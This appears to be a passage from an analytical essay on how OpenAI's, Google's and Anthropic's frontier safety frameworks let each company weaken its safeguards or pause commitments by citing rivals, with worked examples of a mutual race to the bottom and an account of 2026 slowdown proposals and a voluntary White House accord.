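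Under a less noticeable passage, the advisory group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This passage may matter more because the conditions on lowering safeguards do not cover this routine judgement. A careless rival could therefore make OpenAI more willing to release a model without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its standards.

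OpenAI has since published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* on how its practices fit laws in California and the European Union. When introducing it, OpenAI said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach.

### Google: what other models already make possible

If a model could help people cause severe harm, Google considers, as an ordinary part of its risk assessment, what similar public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Where those models are just as capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk.

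This factor is missing from the list for models that might escape human control or greatly speed up AI research. The omission makes sense because a terrorist who can get help from one model may not need a second, whereas one company's loss of control over its AI doesn't make another company's AI safer.

For protection against theft, though, Google can compare itself with other developers for both kinds of danger. It may accept security that matches what they apply to similar models, even if this is below the level it recommends. This is a weaker condition than OpenAI's clause, which requires OpenAI to do better than the rival.

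Google argues that some precautions achieve little unless everyone adopts them. Guarding one model closely doesn't help much if thieves can steal an equally capable one elsewhere. Google recommends very strong security for models that could fully automate the work of its AI researchers, but emphasises that the whole field must adopt it.

Google aims to share relevant information with governments if a model poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with. It does not promise to tell the public when a rival's weak safeguards have helped justify a release. The newsletter review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

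### Anthropic: from a pause to a conditional delay

Anthropic's original rule was much firmer. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to meet its own safety requirements. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it ruled out using rivals as an excuse, because dangerous models elsewhere would not make its own acceptable.

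Anthropic allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The company could then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments and after making its case as publicly as it could.

The 2023 policy also contained an explicit safety buffer. Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger a warning at about one-sixth of the effective computing power at which it would become dangerous. Because this buffer was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, a model should not have been able to become dangerous without first triggering a warning.

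Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 but did not give competition as the reason. It said the science of testing was too immature to determine exactly how large the buffer should be. In the theoretical models, however, uncertainty about where the danger begins is the main reason to have a buffer.

By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a much wider exception for rivals. The company would still pause training if it lacked the security that a new model needed. But a footnote allowed it to lower its requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger level without equivalent safeguards, creating a serious risk for the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its requirements, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

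Unlike OpenAI's clause, this one could have taken effect before the rival had done anything, based only on a convincing forecast of the rival's advance.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite. It replaced the pledge to pause, which Semafor described as a "binary trigger", with more flexible responses. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

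The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list includes keeping its existing protections against people with basic technical training who want to make chemical or biological weapons, which is firmer than the 2025 footnote on this point. The second list contains most of the demanding precautions for more advanced AI, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone.

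Anthropic makes three promises that depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress in AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
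- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches their precautions.
- If a competitor has a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying anything.

None of these promises requires a company to delay in a close race with one careless or secretive rival, which is when the pressure to keep going is strongest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and a revision in April made this option explicit, but the company remains free not to pause.

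Anthropic's procedural requirements are stricter than its promises. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months. If the risk from AI across the industry is high and Anthropic partly justifies going ahead by pointing to other companies, it must explain how its models and precautions compare with theirs and how this affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When this argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company.

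### What happens when nobody knows what a rival is doing

A rival's secrecy has opposite effects under the OpenAI and Anthropic rules. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival is careless before it lowers its own safeguards, so the safeguards stay in place if it cannot find out. Anthropic's second promise applies only when it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful, so without that evidence it has no duty to match them.

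A company may not need strong evidence about every competitor before it tries slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's example of reciprocal pacing, a 17% chance that the rival would reciprocate was enough, though a company may lose more from a real delay.

If every company adopted Anthropic's second promise, each would be willing to match the others' precautions, but each might wait for the others to demonstrate theirs first.

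### Two readings of a conditional rule

Defenders of conditional rules argue that an unconditional pause would give the lead to whoever cares least about safety. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated Anthropic's rewrite, also thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers public goals.

Their argument is strongest when a company's rivals really are more dangerous than it is, and weaker when the companies are about equally careful, as the three labs are in Gan's model.

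Critics answer that a company can always point to a rival. Mowshowitz says Anthropic abandoned commitments including a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and asks how far the company broke its word. That depends on which version a reader relied on. In the 2023 version, Anthropic said it would lower its requirements because of competitors only in an extreme emergency, but a footnote in the 2025 version gave fair warning that competitors might lead it to lower them.

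The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* finds that the companies' frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide. The institute also urges Anthropic to reverse part of the February rewrite. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that laws in California, New York and the European Union build on these frameworks, so their wording matters beyond the companies.

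Both sides can be right. Suppose two companies each have a model that would give terrorists a 10% chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack. Better safeguards would cut this to 1%, and terrorists always use whichever model has weaker safeguards. Each company can truthfully say that improving its safeguards alone would leave the risk at 10%, but if both improved theirs, the risk would fall to 1%.

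Citing rivals is a much weaker excuse if terrorists would try both models and each attempt is independent. In that case, one company's improvement lowers the risk from 19% to about 11%. A company that cites its rivals should therefore have evidence that terrorists would switch to another model.

### How two companies can lower their standards in turn

Mutual clauses can also leave safeguards weaker than they started. Suppose companies A and B both block 90% of dangerous requests. Each has a rule like OpenAI's that lets it lower its safeguards as long as they stay at least one percentage point above its rival's. Each also underestimates its rival's blocking rate by five points because it cannot see all of the rival's protections.

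| Review | Company | Rival really blocks | Rival appears to block | Company lowers its own level to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 90% | 85% | 86% |
| 2 | B | 86% | 81% | 82% |
| 3 | A | 82% | 77% | 78% |
| 4 | B | 78% | 73% | 74% |

After four reviews, A lets through 22% of dangerous requests and B lets through 26%, up from 10% at the start. Neither company has knowingly broken its rule, and each believes it is the safer one.

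The slide depends on each company underestimating the other's level. If both could measure accurately, neither would see a weaker rival, so neither would move. Even if A had started at 80% for some other reason, B could drop only to 81%, and the process would end there. In general, each review takes a company below its rival's true level by the size of the error minus the required margin. A margin of more than five points would stop the slide in this example. Under a rule like Google's for security, where matching is enough, the margin is zero and any underestimate can start a slide.

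OpenAI's promise to share information about its safeguards therefore matters, because if A shows B how good its protections are, B has less reason to lower its own. The requirement that a change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk also helps, but only if the company counts the effect of its rival's likely response, since each of the four steps might look small enough to pass by itself.

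The same kind of clause can bring standards back up, because a company that must stay ahead of its rival has to raise its standards when the rival does. But one of them has to raise its standards first, and neither company's clause gives it a reason to do so.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

Company leaders spent much of 2026 calling for measures that would also bind their rivals. At the World Economic Forum in January, Hassabis and Amodei were open to a pause if every competitor joined. Such a pause can fail if one company refuses. Semafor reported that both had suggested no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

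In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that investing in safety was no longer enough and that developers also had to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. He added that progress would still seem fast. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably within days.

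Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, counts three steps in the essay's plan. Only the first is a commitment by Anthropic, which would give outside evaluators a desk, an access badge and a laptop inside the company. The other two are requests to everyone else. The commitment could still affect the pace of AI development, because rivals are more likely to reciprocate a slowdown that independent evaluators can see.

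Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. The terms of a slowdown determine whether it would favour the leader. Anthropic would keep its place if every company slowed by the same proportion, but would give up its lead under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing rule.

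On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on what the White House now calls "Super Intelligence". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* lists executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX at the meeting. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by their boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories did not rule out later legislation. Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord currently has no legal force.

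The reported terms do not limit how fast a company may develop AI, so a company could pass every audit without slowing down. The audits could still help with a slowdown if the companies shared the results, because those results might provide the strong evidence about competitors that Anthropic's second promise requires.

Audits could show only that the companies that signed are careful, and all six are American. Within days, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). If a Chinese developer comes close to building a highly capable model, American audits alone cannot show that every competitor is careful.

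At the end of November, Amodei published a sequel that proposed principles for AI legislation and described what Anthropic had already done voluntarily to follow them. He also disclosed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic's own rules allow it to delay without any promise from its rivals. A law requiring such delays would bind careless American companies as well as careful ones, but not developers in China.
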